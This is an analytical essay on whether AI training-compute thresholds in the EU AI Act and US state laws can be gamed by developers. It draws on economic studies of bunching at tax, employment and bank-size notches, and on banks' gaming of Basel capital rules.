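Their figure for reuse is an upper estimate. It rests partly on distilled models about ten times smaller than their parents, and on experiments in which a program trained with help from earlier programs needed 9.58 times fewer steps. In other experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They warn that most of this research was not designed to measure such reductions. They also describe how a developer might exploit reuse by training a parent model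 above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a smaller model distilled from it.

In their inference example, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations per request. Raising that to 10^14 should make it perform like a model trained on 10^26 FLOP. (They raise it to 10^15 and count that as three factors of ten, but it is four.) For most tasks the gains level off around 10^14, but in mathematics and programming they continue, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

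There is little newer evidence on this exchange rate. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the same ratio, with 10^24 operations standing in for 10^26, but only as an illustration. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would take this route, because it makes every answer more expensive. That objection weakens as inference gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of inference at a fixed GPQA Diamond score by a factor of about 3.2 a year. But inference cannot replace all training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of computation per request.

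The corrections would also be hard to apply. A model has no single inference budget, since one customer may want a quick reply and another may leave the same model working for hours. A fixed factor for reuse would misjudge many models. If the EU lowered its threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP, a developer that trained with 2×10^24 using a method that saves 60% of the compute would be above it, even though training the same model from scratch would have taken only 5×10^24. If another developer could match DistilBERT's ratio, it could train with 5×10^23, stay below the threshold, and get almost the capability of a model trained with 1.7×10^25.

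Developers would then have a reason to look for methods that save more compute than the official factor accounts for. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated their factors from models whose developers had no legal advantage to gain from saving more, so the Lucas critique applies to the corrections as well as to the original threshold.

### Developers save compute without any rule

Everything described so far could happen without AI laws. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), an essay on AI policy, compares compute thresholds with the many laws that put heavier duties on larger companies. Companies generally want to grow, whereas AI developers already want to cut computation because it is a cost. A compute threshold therefore strengthens an existing incentive, which makes the threshold's own effect hard to see.

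GPT-5 is the clearest example of a developer training with less compute for commercial reasons. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

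Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new training methods and competition, and does not mention any law. Reasoning training let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of older post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator looking only at the final training run would have seen compute fall while capability and total compute spending both rose.

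To find the effect of a rule, researchers would first need to know how fast efficiency rises without one, and their estimates differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That estimate matches the median of the direct estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, gets either 16 or 60 times a year from the same models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), depending on the averaging method. *The Closing Window* (2026) draws a range from earlier work that starts at 3 times a year.

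The table shows how much compute would be needed after two years to match the capability of a model trained on 10^25 FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.9×10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 1.1×10^24 FLOP |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 FLOP |
| 60 times | MIRI's higher figure | 2.8×10^21 FLOP |

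These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, while MIRI's tracks whichever developer reaches a given capability level with the least compute. Gaming of benchmarks would also inflate any estimate that uses benchmark scores to measure capability. If a law led developers to double their efficiency, as in the invented example, nobody could detect the law's effect by comparing the total gain with such an uncertain trend.

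A better test would use the fact that chip time gets more expensive gradually as a training run grows, whereas legal duties begin at the threshold. Developers who economise on compute only because it is expensive should do so at every size, while those who do so because of the rule should mostly be those whose next model would otherwise end up a little above the threshold. The rule is also a likely cause if a developer shifts work to operations that don't count towards the threshold and its total bill goes up, since a developer that only wanted to save money would have no reason to do this.

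For models with many users, ordinary costs can favor more training compute rather than less. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that each answer takes less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold. If the developer of a heavily used model instead trains it less and uses more compute for each answer, the cost of running the model is a poor explanation for that choice.

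Researchers could also compare periods with and without a rule, but other things change between those periods too. No threshold of 10^26 operations was in force in the United States between January 2025, when the executive order ended, and January 2026, when California's law began. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that level. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ending the order might have encouraged developers to use more compute. But the same report estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so they could have passed 10^26 even if the order had stayed in force.

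No study appears to have separated the effect of rules from the effect of costs in weakening the link between training compute and capability. The data would be hard to get, because many developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to find models that might have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and for several of them the developers had published too little for a direct estimate. A compute figure inferred from a model's capability cannot show whether the link between the two has weakened.

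### The largest training runs still tend to lead

The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, and they do not conclude that regulators should stop using it. A regulator that only wants to decide which models to examine more closely does not need to predict exactly what each one can do.

Developments in 2026 support Epoch's prediction that GPT-5's smaller training run would be an exception. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The number of chips alone does not give the total training compute, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. In September 2026,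 the model ranked first on Epoch's index of general capability with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Reaching the frontier with a small training run may also be technically hard. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, came from improvements that work better the more compute a developer uses. In its experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Efficiency (E) therefore depends partly on compute (C), so a developer that cuts its compute to avoid a threshold also loses some efficiency. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so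 applying this result to models near 10^25 FLOP means extrapolating very far. Distillation has a similar limit, because the student model needs a strong parent, which somebody has to train with a lot of compute.

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but not always. Epoch mentions in its account of GPT-5 that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating competitors' best models.

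How useful a compute threshold remains depends on what it is for. If it is meant to find the most advanced models of the day, it can work even while efficiency improves, as long as the largest runs stay above it. It works less well for finding every model that can do a particular dangerous task, because a developer may later reach that ability with far less compute and stay below the threshold. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds as this happens, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

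## Do developers stay just below thresholds?

A developer that plans to train a model with 1.1×10^25 FLOP could avoid the EU's extra duties by making the run about 10% smaller. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry the law gives companies a reason to stop just below 10^26 operations, or to organise their business so that revenue stays under $500 million. Economists have tested similar predictions about taxpayers, employers, carmakers and banks, and their methods would work on AI models too if the data were good enough.

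### How economists detect bunching

Economists call a threshold a notch if the total cost jumps there, so that being just above it is worse than being just below it. Most income taxes avoid notches by applying a higher rate only to income above the threshold, which creates a kink instead. In Pakistan, each bracket's rate applied to the whole income. A self-employed person whose income rose from 500,000 rupees to 500,001 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax, and had to earn well over 12,500 more to get back to the same take-home pay. Anyone with an income slightly above 500,000 could have worked less and kept more.

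If people respond to a notch, more of them than expected report incomes just below it and fewer than expected report incomes just above it. The excess below the notch is called bunching. To measure it, researchers must estimate how many people would have reported those incomes without the notch. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) develops a way to do this. *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (Waseem, 2013) describes the steps in a chapter based on Kleven and Waseem's joint work.

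Kleven and Waseem sorted tax returns into income bins 500 rupees wide and counted the returns in each. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the notch, and used it to predict how many returns those bins would have held without the notch. Bunching is the number of returns below the notch in excess of the prediction, and the missing mass is the shortfall above it. The two should be equal, because everyone who bunches has come from above the notch. To find where the gap ends, they therefore kept extending the excluded range upwards and refitting the curve until the shortfall equalled the excess. The person at the far end of the gap is the marginal buncher, who is indifferent between coming down to the notch and staying put.

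Round numbers complicate this because people who keep poor records tend to report incomes like 300,000 or 500,000, and governments tend to put thresholds at the same figures. Kleven and Waseem therefore analysed separately the people whose reported incomes were not multiples of 1,000. For the full sample, they used the excess of people at round numbers without a threshold to estimate how much of the excess at the thresholds was only rounding.

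Their data covered about 4 million observations from 2006 to 2009. Among self-employed people who did not round their incomes, the bunching at the four notches they studied most closely was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of returns the curve predicted for a typical bin. The gap closed 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each notch, which means the most responsive people cut their reported income by around 10%.

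Yet between 51% and 86% of people with incomes in the range that made no sense stayed there. Some had probably misunderstood the tax. On 15–30% of returns in that range, the stated tax did not match the stated income, compared with 5–10% among people just below a notch. Bunching also grew over the four years, and people who filed every year left the range sooner. The response soon after a rule begins may therefore be weaker than the eventual one.

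*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), an earlier version of the study, uses a 2008 tax reform in Pakistan as a check. The reform let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, which in effect removed the notches for anyone who wanted to pay less tax. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was not statistically significant.

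### Employers, carmakers and banks

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and report its employment contracts to the authorities every month. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, which means that the number of firms falls in a straight line as size increases when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. France had more firms with about 46 to 49 employees than expected from this pattern, and fewer with 50 to about 59. Above that, the power law resumed at a lower level.

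From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The jump in cost at the threshold itself was only about a fifth of one worker's pay, so even a small jump can have a visible effect when there are many firms and an accurate count. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Firms just below the threshold were also more productive than their size would suggest, as one would expect if some had held back from growing.

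Part of the peak at 49 employees may come from false reporting. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* finds the peak in the sizes that employers declare to the tax authorities, but not in sizes reconstructed from the social security records of individual workers. It concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure they declare. IPP's policy brief on the same question, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, therefore urges caution with estimates that assume firms comply fully at 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting could explain much of their result, because employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison. They still found a drop at 50, although a less clear one, when they counted employees using a second dataset with information on individual workers.

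The disagreement matters for AI because developers report their own compute. A cluster of reported figures just below 10^25 FLOP could mean that developers trained smaller models, or that they trained the same models and chose lower estimates.

Carmakers may be a better comparison for AI developers than Pakistani taxpayers, because in both industries a few large companies with engineers and lawyers decide each product's figure. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American policies with notches, the Gas Guzzler Tax on cars that use a lot of fuel and the mandatory fuel economy labels. They found that manufacturers precisely manipulated their cars' fuel economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment. Half or more of the taxpayers near a Pakistani notch did not respond to it, but large companies with such staff are less likely to overlook a threshold.

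American banks face additional rules when their total assets exceed certain thresholds. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, a bank with more than $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a bad economy, and accept a cap on the fees it earns from debit cards. A bank with more than $50 billion also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements and prepare a yearly plan for winding itself down if it failed. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, showed banks bunching below $10 billion. It also noted that the stress test requirement applied only after a bank had exceeded the threshold for four quarters in a row, so briefly exceeding it did not trigger the requirement.

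Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the distorted distribution of bank sizes to estimate what the rules cost. Nineteen years of bank reports let them compare the distribution before and after the Act. They reasoned that a bank gives up profitable growth to stay below a threshold only if crossing it would cost more. They found substantial costs, but according to Columbia Business School, where Xiao teaches, the costs that banks report may be much higher than those inferred from their behaviour.

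Regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold in 2019 with four size categories that add duties in smaller steps. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) examined 2016 to 2023 and found that bunching just below $50 billion declined. Like the evidence from the Pakistani reform, this decline makes it hard to argue that the banks had gathered there for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

### How far would an AI developer come down?

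These studies suggest that some AI developers will respond to a notch, but the size of the response depends on what they lose by training a smaller model. A simple model shows how. Suppose a developer has a preferred amount of training compute, at which any further gain in capability is no longer worth the extra expense. A small change from that amount costs almost nothing, because the developer was nearly indifferent to the last few operations anyway. Larger changes cost disproportionately more. One way to write this is

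loss = ½ · k · (Δ ln C)²

where Δ ln C is the difference between the natural logarithms of the preferred and the actual compute, and k is an amount of money that determines how fast the loss grows. If k is $200 million, training with 10% less compute than planned costs the developer $1.1 million, and halving the compute costs $48 million.

Crossing the threshold costs F, the expense of all the duties that begin there. A developer whose preferred run is above the threshold will come down to it if the loss from doing so is less than F. The marginal developer, like the marginal buncher in Pakistan, is indifferent:

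½ · k · (Δ ln C)² = F, and so Δ ln C = √(2F/k)

With invented values of $5 million for F and $200 million for k, this comes to √0.05, or about 0.22. Since e^0.22 is about 1.25, only developers planning runs up to about 25% above the threshold would reduce them to the threshold. For the EU threshold, that means runs between 10^25 and 1.25×10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 2×10^25 FLOP would pay for compliance and train the model at its planned size.

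| Cost of crossing (F) | Cost of deviating (k) | Largest planned run that would come down to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200 million | 1.1×10^25 |
| $5 million | $200 million | 1.25×10^25 |
| $20 million | $200 million | 1.6×10^25 |
| $5 million | $1 billion | 1.1×10^25 |
| $5 million | $8 million | 3.1×10^25 |

Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of the duties only doubles the distance on the logarithmic scale. A company that expects to earn billions from a model probably has a high k, which narrows the range further.

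The last row applies to a developer with a good substitute for counted compute. The hypothetical developer in the previous section could halve its training compute by paying for research, at a net cost of $2 million. That implies a k of only about $8 million, at which a developer would reduce its compute to stay below the threshold even if it had planned to use as much as three times that amount. It would also lose little or no capability. How far above the threshold bunching extends therefore depends mostly on how easily developers can replace the operations that the law counts. Nobody has published an estimate of k, so this range is unknown.

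F also differs between companies. It is smaller for a developer that already has a model above the threshold, because that developer has already hired the staff and written the procedures. In California and New York, any one model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and keeping its next model below that doesn't change its status. The companies most likely to stay just below the threshold are those whose largest model would otherwise be slightly over it.

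Because later training also counts toward the threshold, a cautious developer would probably leave some room and aim for perhaps 9×10^24 FLOP. That would spread the excess of models below the threshold over a wider range and make it harder to detect.

### What the existing data can show

Epoch AI has compiled the best-known public list of models near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the version covering models through mid-2025, Epoch estimates that 33 models are at or above the threshold. It lists another 22 as probably below, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

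Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and six of those are between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP. That range holds more models than any other range of the same proportional width on the list. If developers were bunching as the $5 million example predicts, it should be nearly empty.

Most of the list covers a period when crossing the threshold had little or no consequence, so it does not show that developers ignore the threshold. Several of the listed models were already on sale when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could not enforce the extra duties until August 2026, though developers might have prepared early.

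The estimates are also too rough to show whether developers stay just below the threshold. Epoch inferred many of them from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies about 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch listed it at 1.0×10^25 because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

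The French study suggests that errors of this size would hide a bulge below the threshold. Its gap runs from 49 employees to about 59, a factor of 1.2, which is close to the factor of 1.25 in the AI example. Garicano and colleagues calculated how different amounts of measurement error would change the distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.15 on the natural logarithm of firm size, the bulge was still visible. At 0.5, it was almost impossible to see. An average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0, if the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale.

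Suppose five developers had planned runs spread evenly between 10^25 and 1.25×10^25 FLOP, and all five responded to the law by cutting their runs to just below the threshold. A benchmark-based list would have put an average of 2.7 of the five models above the threshold before the cuts, and 2.5 after them.

The problem is worse if developers make up for the lost compute with better methods, because their models would then score like larger ones. A method that infers compute from scores would mistakenly put the developers most successful at avoiding the rule above the threshold.

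Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, mostly because it could calculate them from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from the hardware. But these two methods give results that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the width of the gap.

### Why many models are far above the threshold

Large developers have strong reasons not to stay just below a fixed threshold for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, or by 25% in less than two months. A developer that follows this trend might find it worthwhile to keep one model below 10^25 FLOP, but a year later its preferred run would be 4.6 times the threshold. With the same invented k, staying below would then cost about $230 million, while the duties it avoided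 would cost $5 million.

Epoch's estimates fit this. It puts xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, which is 46 times the EU threshold and well above California's. Whatever the duties cost, a company training on that scale is not trying to avoid them by economising on operations. (Not everyone agrees on where Grok-3 stands. Brookings wrote, after California's governor had signed the law in September 2025, that no current model met the threshold of 10^26 operations.)

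Notches could still affect AI companies despite these models, because the theory does not predict that developers would scale down models far above a threshold to get below it. In Pakistan, too, people with incomes far above a notch paid the higher tax, while others bunched below it. However, the growth trend suggests that any one developer will bunch only briefly, unless it has stopped scaling up.

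A model can fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if its developer isn't trying to avoid the law. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it because they are small. Companies build small models because they are cheaper to run, and would keep building them without the Act.

### What would settle the question

To tell whether developers stay just below a threshold, researchers would need accurate compute figures for models on both sides of it. The EU's notification rule provides figures only for models above the threshold, so researchers could see a gap just above it but not an excess just below. For models below it, the AI Office would have to request the technical documentation that most developers must keep. If accurate, figures to two significant digits would be precise enough to detect a gap of 25%.

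Reported compute totals may not be accurate, since the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. If reported totals clustered between 9×10^24 and 10^25, researchers would have to compare them with records that developers don't control, such as cloud companies' billing records. A cluster in both would mean that developers were training with less compute, while a cluster only in the reports would mean that they were choosing favourable estimates, as some French employers seem to have done.

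The small number of models is a harder problem. Epoch's list has 23 estimates between 1.0 and 6.4×10^25 FLOP. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three would fall in any 25%-wide range, and a given range would be empty by chance about 6% of the time. So even with perfect figures, an empty range just above 10^25 would have been only moderate evidence of bunching. The test is also weaker if many developers don't respond to the threshold, just as many Pakistani taxpayers didn't respond to theirs. Researchers could add several years of models, but they would have to allow for the growth in compute over that time.

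An excess of models just below 10^25 FLOP would be better evidence that developers deliberately stay under the threshold if there were no excess below 2×10^25 or 5×10^25, where no duties begin. Rounding could still explain some of the excess. For example, Inflection reported exactly 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which may be a rounded figure. The evidence would be stronger if the EU raised its threshold and the excess moved to the new one. American regulators provided a similar test for banks when they removed the $50 billion threshold, and it strengthened the evidence there.

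Researchers could also check whether models slightly below a compute threshold are unusually capable for their compute, just as French firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees were unusually productive. The models should be if their developers used better methods in place of more compute to stay below the threshold. This test requires compute estimates that don't depend on benchmark scores, which rules out most of those available now.

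With so few developers, a regulator might learn more from their planning documents than from any distribution of training compute. Developers have to budget for a training run of this size and reserve chips months in advance. If a company had reserved enough chips for 1.2×10^25 FLOP and then cut the run to 9.5×10^24 after its lawyers explained the threshold, the documents would show both the size it had preferred and why it cut the run.

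## What does the gaming of bank capital rules show?

Some American banks held their total assets, which are fairly easy to measure, just below a threshold. The main capital rules depend instead on how risky a bank's assets are, which is much harder to observe. Regulators first sorted assets into a few crude risk categories, then let large banks use their own models, and later added limits on those models.

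A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. A bank that funds $100 million of loans with $8 million of capital and $92 million of deposits can lose $8 million before its depositors lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital, partly because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so other people bear some of the losses. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

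### Two loans with the same weight

In 1988 a committee of supervisors from 12 countries agreed on a common minimum, now called Basel I. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gave each type of asset a risk weight. Most rich countries' government debt had a weight of 0%, most short-term lending to other banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and ordinary company loans 100%. (National regulators could also use a 10% weight for some public-sector debt.) The rule was

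capital ≥ 8% × the sum of (weight × amount)

A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for the same amount of mortgages, and none for government bonds with a zero weight. The Committee admitted to "some broad-brush judgements" in the weights. It preferred weights to a plain ratio of capital to total assets partly because that ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets.

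Loans to very safe companies and to shaky ones both carried the 100% weight. The table compares two hypothetical $100 million loans made by a bank that pays 4% on deposits.

| | Safer company | Riskier company |
|---|---|---|
| Required capital | $8 million | $8 million |
| Interest received in a year | $5.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Interest paid on $92 million of deposits | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
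| Expected loss | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Expected profit | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |
| Return on the required capital | 14% | 29% |
| Loss in a bad year | $2 million | $10 million |

A bank with $8 million of capital can keep only one of these loans. If its shareholders expect a return of 20%, it will keep the riskier one and sell the safer one, perhaps to a pension fund that the rule does not cover. Its capital ratio is 8% whichever loan it keeps. In a bad year, its capital would easily cover the loss on the safer loan but not the loss on the riskier one.

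### Moving the loans but keeping the risk

David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described more elaborate methods in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). With these methods, which he called regulatory capital arbitrage, a bank lowers its measured risk with little or no reduction in its actual risk. In a review of Basel I for the Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues also distinguished arbitrage from the simpler method of moving to riskier assets with the same risk weight.

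Many of Jones's examples involve securitisation, in which a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company that pays for them by selling securities to investors. Suppose a bank sells $100 million of loans this way but promises to cover the first $3 million of losses. If losses are likely to be about $1 million and almost certain not to exceed $3 million, the bank has kept nearly all the risk. Under the American rules of the time, its required capital nevertheless fell from $8 million to $3 million. If the separate company made the loans itself and the bank only guaranteed the first $3 million of losses, the rules treated the guarantee as an ordinary $3 million loan, so the bank needed only $240,000 of capital for the same risk.

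Jones thought some of this arbitrage was useful. Where the rules required far more capital than a loan's risk justified, banks might have given up safe lending altogether without it. But arbitrage also made it harder to tell from the published capital ratios which banks were safe.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied one such structure, the conduit, a separate company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them with debt that it had to renew at least every 30 days. This debt, called asset-backed commercial paper, grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

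Investors considered the paper safe because the banks guaranteed it. A full credit guarantee required as much capital as holding the assets directly, so most banks used a "liquidity guarantee", which required at most a tenth as much. This obliged them to repay investors only if the conduit's assets were not in default. But the contracts usually defined default by something that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The paper almost always matured before the assets met that definition, so the bank still had to repay investors.

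When investors stopped renewing the paper in August 2007, the banks had to take the losses. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

Differences across countries, years and banks suggest that banks set up conduits to save capital, although conduits could have had other uses, such as cheaper funding. Spanish and Portuguese regulators gave no capital relief for liquidity guarantees, and banks there sponsored no conduits. In the United States, conduit growth stalled in 2001 when regulators considered raising the capital requirement for these guarantees, and resumed after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks with less equity for their size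 also issued more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more of the kinds that brought no capital relief.

### Why regulators turned to the banks' own models

If the rule had required $2 million of capital for the safer loan in the invented example and $10 million for the riskier one, the returns would have been 44% and 24%. The bank would have had a reason to keep the safer loan. The Basel Committee could not write a separate weight for every borrower, but large banks already estimated how likely each borrower was to default. Basel II, which banks began to apply in 2007, let them calculate their required capital from those estimates if a supervisor approved their models.

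Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models, and those 45 banks made about half of the loans. Each had to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The estimate was about the company and not the terms of a particular loan, so two banks lending to the same company should have produced similar figures.

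The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. In the meantime, banks also reported default estimates for loans still under the old rules, where the estimates had no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two estimates for the same company in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's required capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

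A recession cannot explain this difference, since both estimates refer to the same company at the same time. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new rules than on the others, which suggests their lending staff knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved the most capital: for borrowers with low estimated risk, at banks short of capital, and at banks with most of their business in lending. The underestimation was also worse when banks could estimate more of the formula's inputs themselves.

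Yet the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing figures, since a loan's default estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. The problem was concentrated in new loans. By 2010, default estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and stress that they are not alleging fraud. They suggest that loan officers may have had less reason to record bad news that didn't appear in a company's accounts. A model that had worked well on earlier loans would then miss some of the risk in later ones, much as Lucas's critique would predict.

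### A model that daily losses can test

Regulators had allowed banks to use their own models for trading risk since the late 1990s. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. To discourage banks from reporting too low a figure, supervisors count how often actual losses exceed it over a year. The required capital is the ten-day value-at-risk multiplied by 3. The multiplier starts to rise with the fifth breach in a year and gradually reaches a maximum of 4.

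Suppose a bank's true one-day value-at-risk is $50 million but it reports $40 million. Required capital is three times the ten-day value-at-risk, which is the one-day figure multiplied by √10. The bank therefore has to hold 3 × √10 × $40 million, or $379 million, instead of $474 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed $40 million on about 3% of days, or about eight times a year, compared with two or three breaches for an honest report. Eight breaches raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $474 million. By then the bank may have held $95 million too little capital for most of a year, possibly when raising new capital would have been very expensive.

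Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this behaviour in 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model should produce. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

Most of that rise could have come from a market shock that no model had predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks with one another in the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. A one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A weak bank may take bigger risks, but that should also raise its reported value-at-risk and leave the number of breaches unchanged.

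Begley and colleagues used the jump in penalties between four breaches and five to test whether the banks losing the most money just happened to have the models that failed worst. A bank just over that line is already under closer supervision, so it has less to lose by under-reporting again. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it, and it is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that point. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study covered only 16 banks. The link between low equity and breaches was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least reliable when regulators most needed them.

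### Basel III puts limits under the models

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept the banks' models but limited how much capital they could save. Under Basel III, a bank must meet the highest of several requirements, including a leverage ratio and an output floor. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of total exposure, whatever its risk weights. The output floor prevents a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If all capital is treated as one kind, the required amount is roughly

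the largest of: 8% × M, 8% × 72.5% × S, and 3% × E

where M is the bank's risk-weighted assets according to its own models, S the same quantity using standard weights, and E its total exposure. Take a bank with M of $350 billion, S of $600 billion and E of $1,000 billion. Its models alone would require $28 billion of capital and the leverage ratio $30 billion, but the output floor requires $34.8 billion. Making its models even more optimistic would save it nothing.

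The leverage ratio matters most for a bank with many assets that the standard weights treat as safe. If S is $200 billion and E is still $1,000 billion, the bank needs $16 billion of capital under the standard calculation but $30 billion under the leverage ratio. It can then replace a large amount of government debt with company loans without needing more capital, so it has the same incentive that the single weight created under Basel I.

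*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argues for simple rules. Basel I took 30 pages and Basel III more than 600, and Haldane and Madouros doubted that the extra detail helped. A model with many parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly, especially when it has few past crises to learn from. Among about 100 large banks, they found that a simple leverage ratio measured before the crisis predicted which banks would fail better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Behn and colleagues likewise conclude that simpler rules, with less discretion for banks, could work better.

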